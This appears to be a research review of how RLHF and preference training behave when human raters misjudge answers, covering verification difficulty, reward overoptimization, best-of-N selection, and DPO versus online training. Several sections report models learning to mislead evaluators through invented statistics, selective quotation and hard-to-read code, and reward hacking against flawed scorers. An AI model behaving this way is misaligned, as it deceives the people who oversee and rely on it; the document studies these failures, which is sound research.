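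They also rewrote the training sentences so that each invented fact had a new answer. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. So what a model accepts can depend on the assertions in its training data, even when they conflict. A reward model trained on what raters have endorsed would probably behave similarly.

In mathematics, the usual argument for a gap between solving and checking is that a solution is a chain of deductions. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes writing a solution as finding a path from the premises to the conclusion, and checking it as testing whether a proposed path is valid. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked every step of three models' solutions to difficult open-ended problems, and each model then judged its own steps. The models judged steps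 correctly more often than they had produced correct ones. This is a low bar, however, because a model that approved all its own steps would judge them correctly exactly as often as it had produced correct ones.

Models don't always use their ability to verify. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) planted contradictions in tax cases. Two models that answered without step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 7.4% and 43.2% of these cases. With a separate call to check only whether the facts were consistent, they declined 70.7% and 78.4%. Checking still takes skill. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each command-line task, and various models picked the attempt they judged most likely to have worked. On the harder benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 closed 65% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. Small models closed 41–45%, although they could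 often produce a working solution themselves.

### Judging one answer and saying what counts

Judging whether a given answer is acceptable is a different task from listing all the acceptable answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 15 English words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed every word that met the rule. The researchers scored the results with F1, which penalizes both wrong inclusions and omissions and equals 1 for a perfect answer. As model size increased from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

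The difference was more serious for code. The same models scored an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 when judging whether programs were correct. When they wrote test suites instead, the suites passed only 19–42% of correct programs, mostly because the models got the expected outputs wrong.

The models could restate a word rule as a short program almost perfectly (about 0.99), so they did represent the rule correctly. When a task has such a rule, letting the model reason first can also remove the problem. For GPT-5.1, this cut the gap on word lists from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning first helped much less reliably with test suites, where the specification is ordinary prose with no compact rule to restate.

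Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, or about three times as often after a correction for false alarms. To notice a missing item, a reviewer has to think of it without seeing it on the page. This is the most relevant result for human raters, who may well have the same trouble with a safety assessment that leaves out the decisive experiment.

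### Is verification easier in general?

Whether *raters* find work easier to check than to produce is an older question. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that they usually do. Leike worked at OpenAI at the time and hoped to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluated it.

Leike starts with computational complexity. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. In practice, solving a problem can take far longer than checking the answer. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) reports algebra problems that a program can check in a millisecond. On two of them, Gemini needed 30 seconds and GPT needed 14 to 16 minutes. On a third, GPT worked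 for two and a half hours and got it wrong.

Leike's everyday examples don't depend on any theorem. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, and when two committees reviewed the same papers they agreed on 77% of the decisions. (That's less impressive than it sounds, since the conference rejects most papers and two committees would often agree by chance.)

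In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2024) thinks this is badly wrong. He points out that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the complexity argument covers only those problems. There are simple counterexamples outside NP. For instance, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether any given program halts.

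Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has a good reply to the halting example. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't understand, you can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Delegation depends on whether checking a particular piece of work takes less effort than doing it, which doesn't require being able to check every conceivable piece of work.

This works well against an honest supplier. Wentworth worries about a supplier who is trying to get past the check, because the dangerous answers are then the ones that look clear but are wrong. Christiano would have someone else, perhaps another AI system, look for the flaw. A hole in a program's security is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, even when the programmer took care to disguise it. Wentworth counters that nobody would notice the flaws that people can't recognize, so not having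 seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Jurors, after all, often can't tell which lawyer has the better argument. Christiano would test this with cases where the truth eventually becomes known, such as attacks that someone carries out, and measure how many hours people need to recognize the flaw.

The same two people have argued about proposals for aligning AI. Wentworth argues that most proposals that look sound to a reviewer aren't, because being sound is an extra, demanding condition. Suppose that $2^{200}$ possible proposals would convince a reviewer and $2^{100}$ of them are right. A convincing proposal picked at random is then right with probability $2^{-100}$, and selecting harder for convincingness does not improve the odds.

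Christiano objects that this argument would prove far too much, since it would apply equally to human researchers and to any reviewer short of near perfection. Nobody picks proposals at random, and when informed critics evaluate work at length, doing good work may soon become easier than fooling everyone. His criticism of the counting seems right, but human researchers are usually trying to be correct as well as convincing, and can examine their own reasoning, which partly explains why their convincing papers are often true. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval weakens this link between being convincing and being true, because the errors that remain will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and some won't resemble the mistakes people make.

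Leike grants several exceptions. Adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and if a reviewer can't safely run code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike's proposal also relies heavily on AI assistance for evaluators, rather than on unaided raters.

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Wentworth's main evidence is household goods, in which close inspection usually reveals flaws the buyer never noticed. A commenter on Wentworth's post replies that this shows only that verification isn't easy, while the claim was that it's easier than generation. The commenter adds that no one is proposing to build their own fridge. Wentworth answers that for a powerful AI system, one property that is essential to survival and hard to verify, such as not being deceptive, is enough to block delegation.

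Preference training depends on how often the raters' labels are right, so it isn't enough that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Judging a proof may take a tenth of the work of writing it and still be too hard for the rater. The relative difficulty matters more to someone deciding whether to hire help.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that how often raters are right will vary by field. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work where the only question is whether a number went up, and fairly optimistic about ordinary science and mathematics, where experiments and proofs help people check the work. Conceptual research, where people can only judge an argument by thinking about it, has a much weaker record, and some alignment research is conceptual.

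### Verifier's law

Wei draws a broader prediction from the difference between checking and solving, and calls it verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei lists five things that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- people agree on which solutions are good;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
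- the result of a check tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. According to Wei, this is because these conditions let a network take many training steps, each with plenty of signal. People can also make a task verifiable by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests.

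A training method can fail even when solutions can be checked. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a search program solved 71% of one kind of code-breaking puzzle, while a fine-tuned language model solved 5%. But the failure was in teaching the search as written-out reasoning, so it is weak evidence about training by trial and error against a checker, which is what Wei mainly has in mind.

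The more important limit is that the check must track quality. A reward model trained on raters' approval can score and rank any number of answers, each in a fraction of a second. Its only failing is that its scores don't track quality closely when the raters can't judge the work well. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. The quick check is whether the diet sounds plausible. If Wei is right that almost anything measurable can be optimized, training on that check should produce diets that sound very plausible, whether or not they work.

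### What to expect when raters follow appearance

A small calculation shows how this could happen with preference data. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, and in 80% of pairs that answer also looks better. Raters always choose it in those pairs. In the other 20%, the wrong answer looks better, and raters choose it three times out of four.

| | Share of pairs | Labels that appearance predicts | Labels that correctness predicts |
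|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer looks better | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It looks worse, and raters reject it | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| It looks worse, and raters choose it | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 95% | 85% |

A reward model that tracks appearance fits 95% of the labels, and one that tracks correctness fits 85%. More labels of the same kind don't help, because the error is systematic. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't help either, since the appearance model will score better on those too.

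If the raters improve and choose the correct answer on three out of four difficult pairs, correctness disagrees with 5% of the labels and appearance with 15%. With enough data, a learner should then settle on correctness. But Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that networks tend toward simple functions, and "looks right" may be much simpler than "is right", so with less data a learner may settle on appearance. A rough model of this tendency counts the bits needed to write down a function plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Correcting errors in 15% of the labels takes about 0.61 bits per label, and correcting 5% takes about 0.29. If correctness takes 1,000 more bits to describe than appearance, appearance has the shorter total until there are about 3,100 comparisons. The 1,000 is invented and networks don't count bits, but the direction should hold for any learner with a strong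 enough bias toward simplicity. This is awkward for the simpler-reward explanation, because the bias that is supposed to give online training its advantage may also lead it to the wrong reward.

Gradient descent can show a similar preference in a very simple setting. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two features, one that always matches the label and one that matches it with probability α. The learned behavior favors the unreliable feature when

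$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the unreliable and the reliable feature in the input. With α at 0.85, as for appearance with the better raters, the unreliable feature needs to be only about 1.4 times as strong.

There is evidence that labels can often be predicted from appearance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the true answer from two options without showing it the question. The model was right 83% of the time on a test of common misconceptions. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. An opening in a teacher's tone predicted the preferred answer in the mathematics part, and formatted headings predicted it in the part on factual accuracy.

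Reward models seem to pick up such cues, sometimes more than the raters do. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that *RM-Bench* found many reward models to be close to chance when style and correctness conflicted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the correlation between surface features and preferences, which averaged +0.36 for trained preference models and −0.12 for people. People slightly disliked the features that the models scored higher, so this looks like the case where the raters are better but the learner rewards appearance anyway.

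A reward model can also give some weight to both appearance and correctness, and the Bradley-Terry model implies what the weights should be. If the weaker raters are right on 99% of the easy pairs instead of all of them, the two weights must add up to log 99, or 4.6, and differ by log 3, or 1.1. Appearance then gets 2.85 and correctness 1.75. Training on that reward would still favor a correct, convincing answer over a wrong, convincing one. So whether training favors correctness depends on whether the reward model learns to give it any weight, which is less likely the harder correctness is to learn.

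In the worse case, it learns only appearance. Suppose that a third of the starting policy's answers are right and convincing, a third are neither, a sixth are right but unconvincing, and a sixth are wrong but convincing, so half are right. (In pairs that differ on both counts, the right answer is then the convincing one 80% of the time, as before.) Suppose also that offline training makes 80% of the answers convincing and online training makes all of them convincing, while two thirds of convincing answers and one third of unconvincing ones are still right. The offline policy is then right 60% of the time and the online policy 67%, so a 20-point lead in convincing answers yields a 7-point lead in right answers.

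Even that lead assumes that training doesn't change the share of convincing answers that are right, and the reward does nothing to preserve that share. If wrong answers are easier to make convincing than right ones, as they may well be on a task the policy can't yet do, the online policy will drift toward them. Once fewer than 60% of its convincing answers are right, it is less accurate than the offline policy, but raters who judge by appearance still prefer it. So on tasks that raters can't check, online training may still win more approval even after it stops producing more correct answers. This is an inference from the explanation and some made-up numbers. Testing it requires tasks where the raters are often wrong and the experimenter knows the right answer.

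## What RLHF does when raters misjudge the answers

Wen and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind in 2024, using two tasks where people in a hurry often make mistakes but the correct answers are known. Researchers have since cited it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A later reanalysis found faults in the setup that weaken half of that evidence.

### More approval, hardly more correct answers

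For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They narrowed each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the unit tests, an average of 34 per problem. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO.

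The reading task had two versions of the training reward. One came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

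Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers, with three minutes per question and the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

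| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after PPO | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged more than half of its answers. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so the errors didn't come from reduced effort. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training.

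Before PPO, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. The model would cite something irrelevant, or start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. After PPO, it stuck to one option and backed it with invented statistics or selective quotation. The programs written after PPO had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. On one problem, the evaluator caught the error in the earlier program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed it in the later one, which passed 26.8%.

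As a control, Wen and colleagues also ran PPO on the true reward, which rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option or passing every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less than it had under the original reward. So PPO could improve the answers when the reward depended on correctness, and much of the misleading behavior came from flaws in the original reward.

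### The faults in the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

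They then gave both networks the whole passage, switched to a newer model (Llama 3.1), and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the training reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations and reran only the version with the general reward model.

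Wen and colleagues reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check a long article either, and that truncation is common in practice. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither the withheld passage nor the truncation.

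The reply seems fair about the reward model, since a scorer without access to the evidence is an extreme but reasonable stand-in for a rater who can't check the work. The shortened passages are harder to defend. A policy that can't find the answer gains little by being honest, so correctness can't rise much, whatever the raters are like. The programming result is more convincing because only about a third of the problem statements were cut short, though a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators couldn't follow.

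Other limits apply to both tasks. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' time or skill, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect an extra hour would remove. The models are also small and old. The effect could be larger or smaller in stronger models, which can produce more right answers but also more convincing arguments for wrong ones. The most important limit is that the study has no offline arm. It compares a model before and after online training, and DPO on equally flawed labels might have misled people just as much. The study can still show that approval and correctness may diverge under online training when the reward rests on a shallow check.

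### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case that shows why an answer's score can differ from its true quality. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. No training takes place, so all that matters is how accurately the scores reflect the answers' quality.

Measure both the true reward G and the score P in standard deviations from the policy's average, and suppose that they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove what selection then achieves. They split each answer's true reward into a part that the score tracks and a part that it doesn't:

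$$G_i = \rho P_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is independent of all the scores. Choosing the highest score is no guide to Z, which therefore averages zero in the chosen answer. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P_i\big].$$

For 16 answers, the expected maximum is about 1.77 standard deviations. A perfect scorer would improve true quality by that much, while a scorer with a correlation of 0.5 would improve it by about 0.88. The weaker scorer would need about 2,900 answers to match what the perfect scorer achieves with 16. Wen and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.5 between programmers' verdicts and correctness, though those weren't Gaussian scores.

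In this model a poor scorer wastes effort but does no harm. As long as ρ is positive, more selection gives better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same thing for independent Gaussian noise, but their experiments came out differently. They had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The score from the large "gold" model climbed, peaked and then fell, which is overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

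$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the KL coefficient), and β sets how strongly the curve bends back. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also helped. Adding a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did.

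The gold model in this experiment stands in for the rater, so the experiment measures only the gap between the training reward and the rater reward. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation, because labelers may also choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

### How selection can make answers worse

Gaussian noise can't produce the fall, so suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns it the top score whatever its quality, such as a fabricated statistic that the scorer can't check. The other answers follow the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the true gain in standard deviations.

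| Answers to choose from | Chance that a fabricator wins | Gain if fabricators are average | Gain if they are 2 standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | −2.00 |

A developer who tried 16 answers and then 100 would see steady progress in both cases.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, answers with extremely high scores are on average no better than answers picked at random, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error.

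A KL penalty may not prevent this. A policy that gives answers that raters overrate by x with probability c/x raises its average score by about c, and if the rating errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence this requires shrinks toward zero as x grows. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's average true reward grows without bound as developers weaken the penalty.

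Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked Gaussian, so heavy tails may not be the usual problem. But the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and they think this fails in practice. Raters' systematic errors are a good reason to agree. If raters reward a confident tone, and the policy uses that tone most on questions it can't answer, then the error depends on the quality of the answer.

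A shared bias b of this kind can do harm even when all the variables are Gaussian. If the scorer rates $G + b$, the correlation ρ has the same sign as $1 + \mathrm{Cov}(G,b)$. When the covariance is below −1, raters prefer worse answers on the whole, and each extra candidate lowers the expected quality of the answer they choose.

The correlation also depends on which policy wrote the answers. Best-of-N draws from the starting policy, but PPO changes the policy, and the correlation can change with it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programmers' share of wrong verdicts rose from 31% to 46% with the same time limit and problems. So testing the raters before training may overstate how well they will do afterwards.

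Newer experiments show the same divergence between training reward and true reward. Reddy M and Karmakar used small programs, whose true reward can be measured by running them, and a simple learned scorer based only on surface features of the code. Choosing among 2,048 programs by running them raised the average true reward from 0.08 to 0.83. Choosing by the learned scorer gave the highest true reward at about 512 programs and only 0.10 at 2,048. In a richer set of programs, the true reward leveled off instead of falling. When they trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score rose while the true reward fell by 90%.

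Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer safe questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and favored refusals. With this reward, training at 2 billion parameters raised the reward but lowered quality by 0.98 on a ten-point scale. At 32 billion parameters, quality still fell by 0.64, and 55% of the responses were worse than before. A reward that also compared responses with reference answers improved average quality at every size.

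Neither experiment used human labels. Reddy M and Karmakar deliberately used a shallow scorer, and Yao and colleagues used a larger model to judge quality. Although the experiments are good evidence of what optimization does to a flawed score, they provide little evidence of how flawed real raters' scores are.

### Whether offline training escapes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO suffers from overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

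Win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference policy, and the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described the curve well. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model degraded most, and IPO degraded less than the other two methods. A DPO policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of summaries with its implicit reward was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries it wrote, so a developer couldn't have used that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

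The cause is different in DPO. PPO finds answers that the scorer overrates, whereas DPO can drift toward answers that nobody scored. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons of the first two responses, one favoring each, and none that involve the third. DPO's loss is then at its lowest whenever the policy makes the first two equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between them, but also of one that always gives the third response.

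In the *Ultra-DPO* experiments, DPO's win rate fell while GRPO's kept rising, so offline training may even be more fragile than online training when raters can judge the answers. Researchers were still working on the problem in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

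These methods deal with responses the data doesn't cover, but not with wrong labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*. Their offline method discourages responses unlike those in the data, and their online method encourages unexplored ones. To handle wrong labels, they give every comparison its own error term and add a penalty that pushes most of these terms to zero. This suits errors from the occasional careless or malicious rater. But a bias that most raters share affects too many labels to look like exceptions, so the method would probably treat it as part of the true preference.

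We can mostly only infer how offline training responds to systematic rater error. DPO learns the raters' shared biases just as a reward model does, but it doesn't generate new answers during training and have them scored. It can make misleading habits already in its data more common, and may exaggerate them, while PPO can also discover misleading habits that aren't in the data. I therefore expect models trained offline to become misleading more slowly, but I don't expect offline training to prevent the problem.

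### Approval as the yardstick

Most measurements of the online advantage measure approval. Swamy and colleagues found a 6-point lead on summaries as judged by gpt-4o, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to find where their policies peaked. This is reasonable for summaries, because a reader can compare the summary with the post. When raters can't check the answers, approval has the same flaw as a measure of quality that it has as a training signal.

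In the best-of-N model, this can hide a failure completely. Suppose that a reward model's score correlates with rater approval at 0.8, that approval correlates with true quality at 0.6, and that the score is related to true quality only through approval. The score then correlates with true quality at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Picking the best of 16 answers raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, approval by 1.41 and true quality by 0.85. Now suppose that the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, so approval and true quality are unrelated. The score still rises by 1.77 and approval by 1.41, but true quality doesn't rise. A reward model that predicted approval better would increase only the gain in approval.

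The same applies when comparing two training methods. On these assumptions, an online policy that leads by 0.5 standard deviations in approval leads by 0.3 standard deviations in true quality if the correlation between approval and true quality is 0.6, and has no lead in true quality if the two are unrelated.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness. The advantage of online training on summaries is no larger than that rise, although win rates and approval rates are on different scales. In the control, training on the true reward made the answers correct more often, yet approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because nothing rewarded the reading model for explaining itself well. A developer who chose between the models by approval would have kept the one trained on the flawed reward.

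Replacing the human evaluators with a strong language model helps only if the model identifies right answers more accurately than they do. Developers often check such a model by measuring how well it agrees with people, but where people are consistently wrong, a model that makes the same mistakes will score higher than one that doesn't.

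## Whether reward models generalize to tasks nobody has checked

When raters can't judge answers to a hard task, developers can still collect reliable comparisons on easier tasks and hope that a reward model trained on them is also accurate on the hard one. How well reward models generalize also matters to the second explanation for the online advantage, which is that explicit reward models stay accurate on responses outside the preference data.

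As a policy trains, it moves toward responses that no rater has seen. Online training scores these responses with an explicit reward model, while offline training ranks them only through the policy's implicit reward, so both extrapolate from the same comparisons. Reward model generalization can explain online training's advantage only if explicit reward models extrapolate better than implicit ones and the best responses are far enough from the data for this to matter.

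### How far the policy has to travel

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies when it helps to sample from the current policy and label the new samples with a reward model trained on the old data. It compares this to offline model-based reinforcement learning, where a learner practices against a learned model instead of the real world.

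Tajwar and colleagues invented preferences about length so that they would know the true reward. In one task, shorter responses were better, and the reference policy rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the reference policy already favored. The third task also rewarded short responses, but they truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data to random, mostly short lengths, so the data looked little like what the reference policy wrote.

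They then ran PPO with longer or shorter delays between sampling a response and training on it. Fresher samples gave a higher true reward in both tasks that rewarded short responses, and made almost no difference when the best length was the average one. Online DPO did better than offline DPO when the best responses were far from the reference policy, and about the same when they were close. Fresher samples also helped on a more realistic chat dataset, which used a separate reward model in place of people.

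Offline training also moves the policy toward unfamiliar responses, but with less control. When Tajwar and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the chat data, the winning and losing responses both became less likely, and responses outside the data, which could be good or bad, became more likely. A larger model trained on pairs that differed more did make the winning responses more likely.

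These results fit the second explanation, because a policy gains from moving far from the data only if the reward model is still accurate there. But Tajwar and colleagues mostly credit the location of the best responses, the coverage of the data, and losses that make bad responses less likely. Length is also about the easiest reward to extrapolate. A network that has learned to prefer 50 words to 100 will probably also prefer 10 to 50, but a network that has learned to judge whether safety assessments are sound may not extrapolate as well.

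Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether explicit reward models extrapolate better than implicit ones. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each model's ranking of a new pair matched the label. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, roughly a tie. On pairs from five other datasets of chat, summaries and answers to questions, it was more accurate in over 90%. Its lead there was small, at about 3% on average and 7% at most.

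The other datasets differed from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that each changed only one thing. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the prompts the same but had a different language model write the responses. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

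They then checked whether the better reward model also produced a better policy. Starting from a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, they ran two more rounds in which the policy wrote responses, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the rankings. The starting model's responses beat GPT-4's in 10.1% of comparisons. After the two rounds, this rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

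Since only the scorer differed, this is the most direct support for the second explanation. But it comes from a single small model. Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit reward models did better on familiar responses, so some of their lead may not come from unfamiliarity.

### Wording, subject and difficulty

A response can be outside the data in several ways, and a reward model may cope with some of them much better than others.

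| What changes | What raters compared | What the reward model has to score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Polite and rude replies to the professor | The same replies, paraphrased or translated |
| Subject | Polite and rude replies to the professor | Working and broken computer programs |
| Difficulty | Right and wrong solutions in school algebra | Right and wrong graduate-level derivations |

To train a model on tasks that raters can't judge, developers need a reward model that generalizes to harder tasks than the ones raters checked. A rater who can judge a reply can usually judge a paraphrase of it, and if the subject is new, developers can often hire raters who know it. Developers have to rely on the reward model's generalization only when a task is too hard for every rater they could hire. Lin and colleagues changed the wording and the subject but didn't vary how hard the pairs were to judge,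 and they left code and reasoning to future work.

Harder tasks usually involve new words and subjects, and they are also longer. Suppose a reward model classifies each step of a solution correctly 98% of the time, however hard the problem is, and its errors are independent. It would then classify every step correctly in 90% of five-step solutions but only 67% of twenty-step ones. So its accuracy on whole solutions can fall on harder problems even if its accuracy on single steps doesn't.

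### Why implicit reward models stumble over new wording

The two kinds of reward model generalize differently, even though they can share the same network, data and loss. Razin and colleagues trace much of the difference to how each computes its score.

An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers written $h_{x,y}$. To see what it learns, Razin and colleagues hold these representations fixed and let only the output layer change. After one training step on a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the reward of some new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

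$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle.$$

The reward for a new response goes up if the network represents it more like the winner than like the loser. Because hidden representations tend to reflect meaning, the reward for a paraphrase of the winner should go up too.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term includes a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. When the training response is the winner, this coefficient is positive for identical tokens but often negative for different tokens that could have appeared in each other's place, because such tokens compete for the same probability.

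Say the policy opens its reply to the professor with "Sorry" 50% of the time, "Apologies" 30% and "Unfortunately" 20%. Training on a winner that begins with "Sorry" might raise that share to 80%, leaving 12% for "Apologies" and 8% for "Unfortunately". With β at 0.1, the implicit reward for opening with "Apologies" changes by 0.1 × log(0.12/0.30), or about −0.09. The change for "Unfortunately" is the same, even though "Apologies" means the same thing as "Sorry".

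Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for single-token responses, with the representations still fixed. An implicit reward model trained by gradient descent fits the training pairs perfectly but ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however good the representations are. Training changes only the output weights of tokens in the training pairs, so the difference in reward between two unseen tokens never changes. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones the same way as in the training data.

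Razin and colleagues then tested paraphrases on longer responses, this time training the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The winning responses agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the losing ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the responses were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

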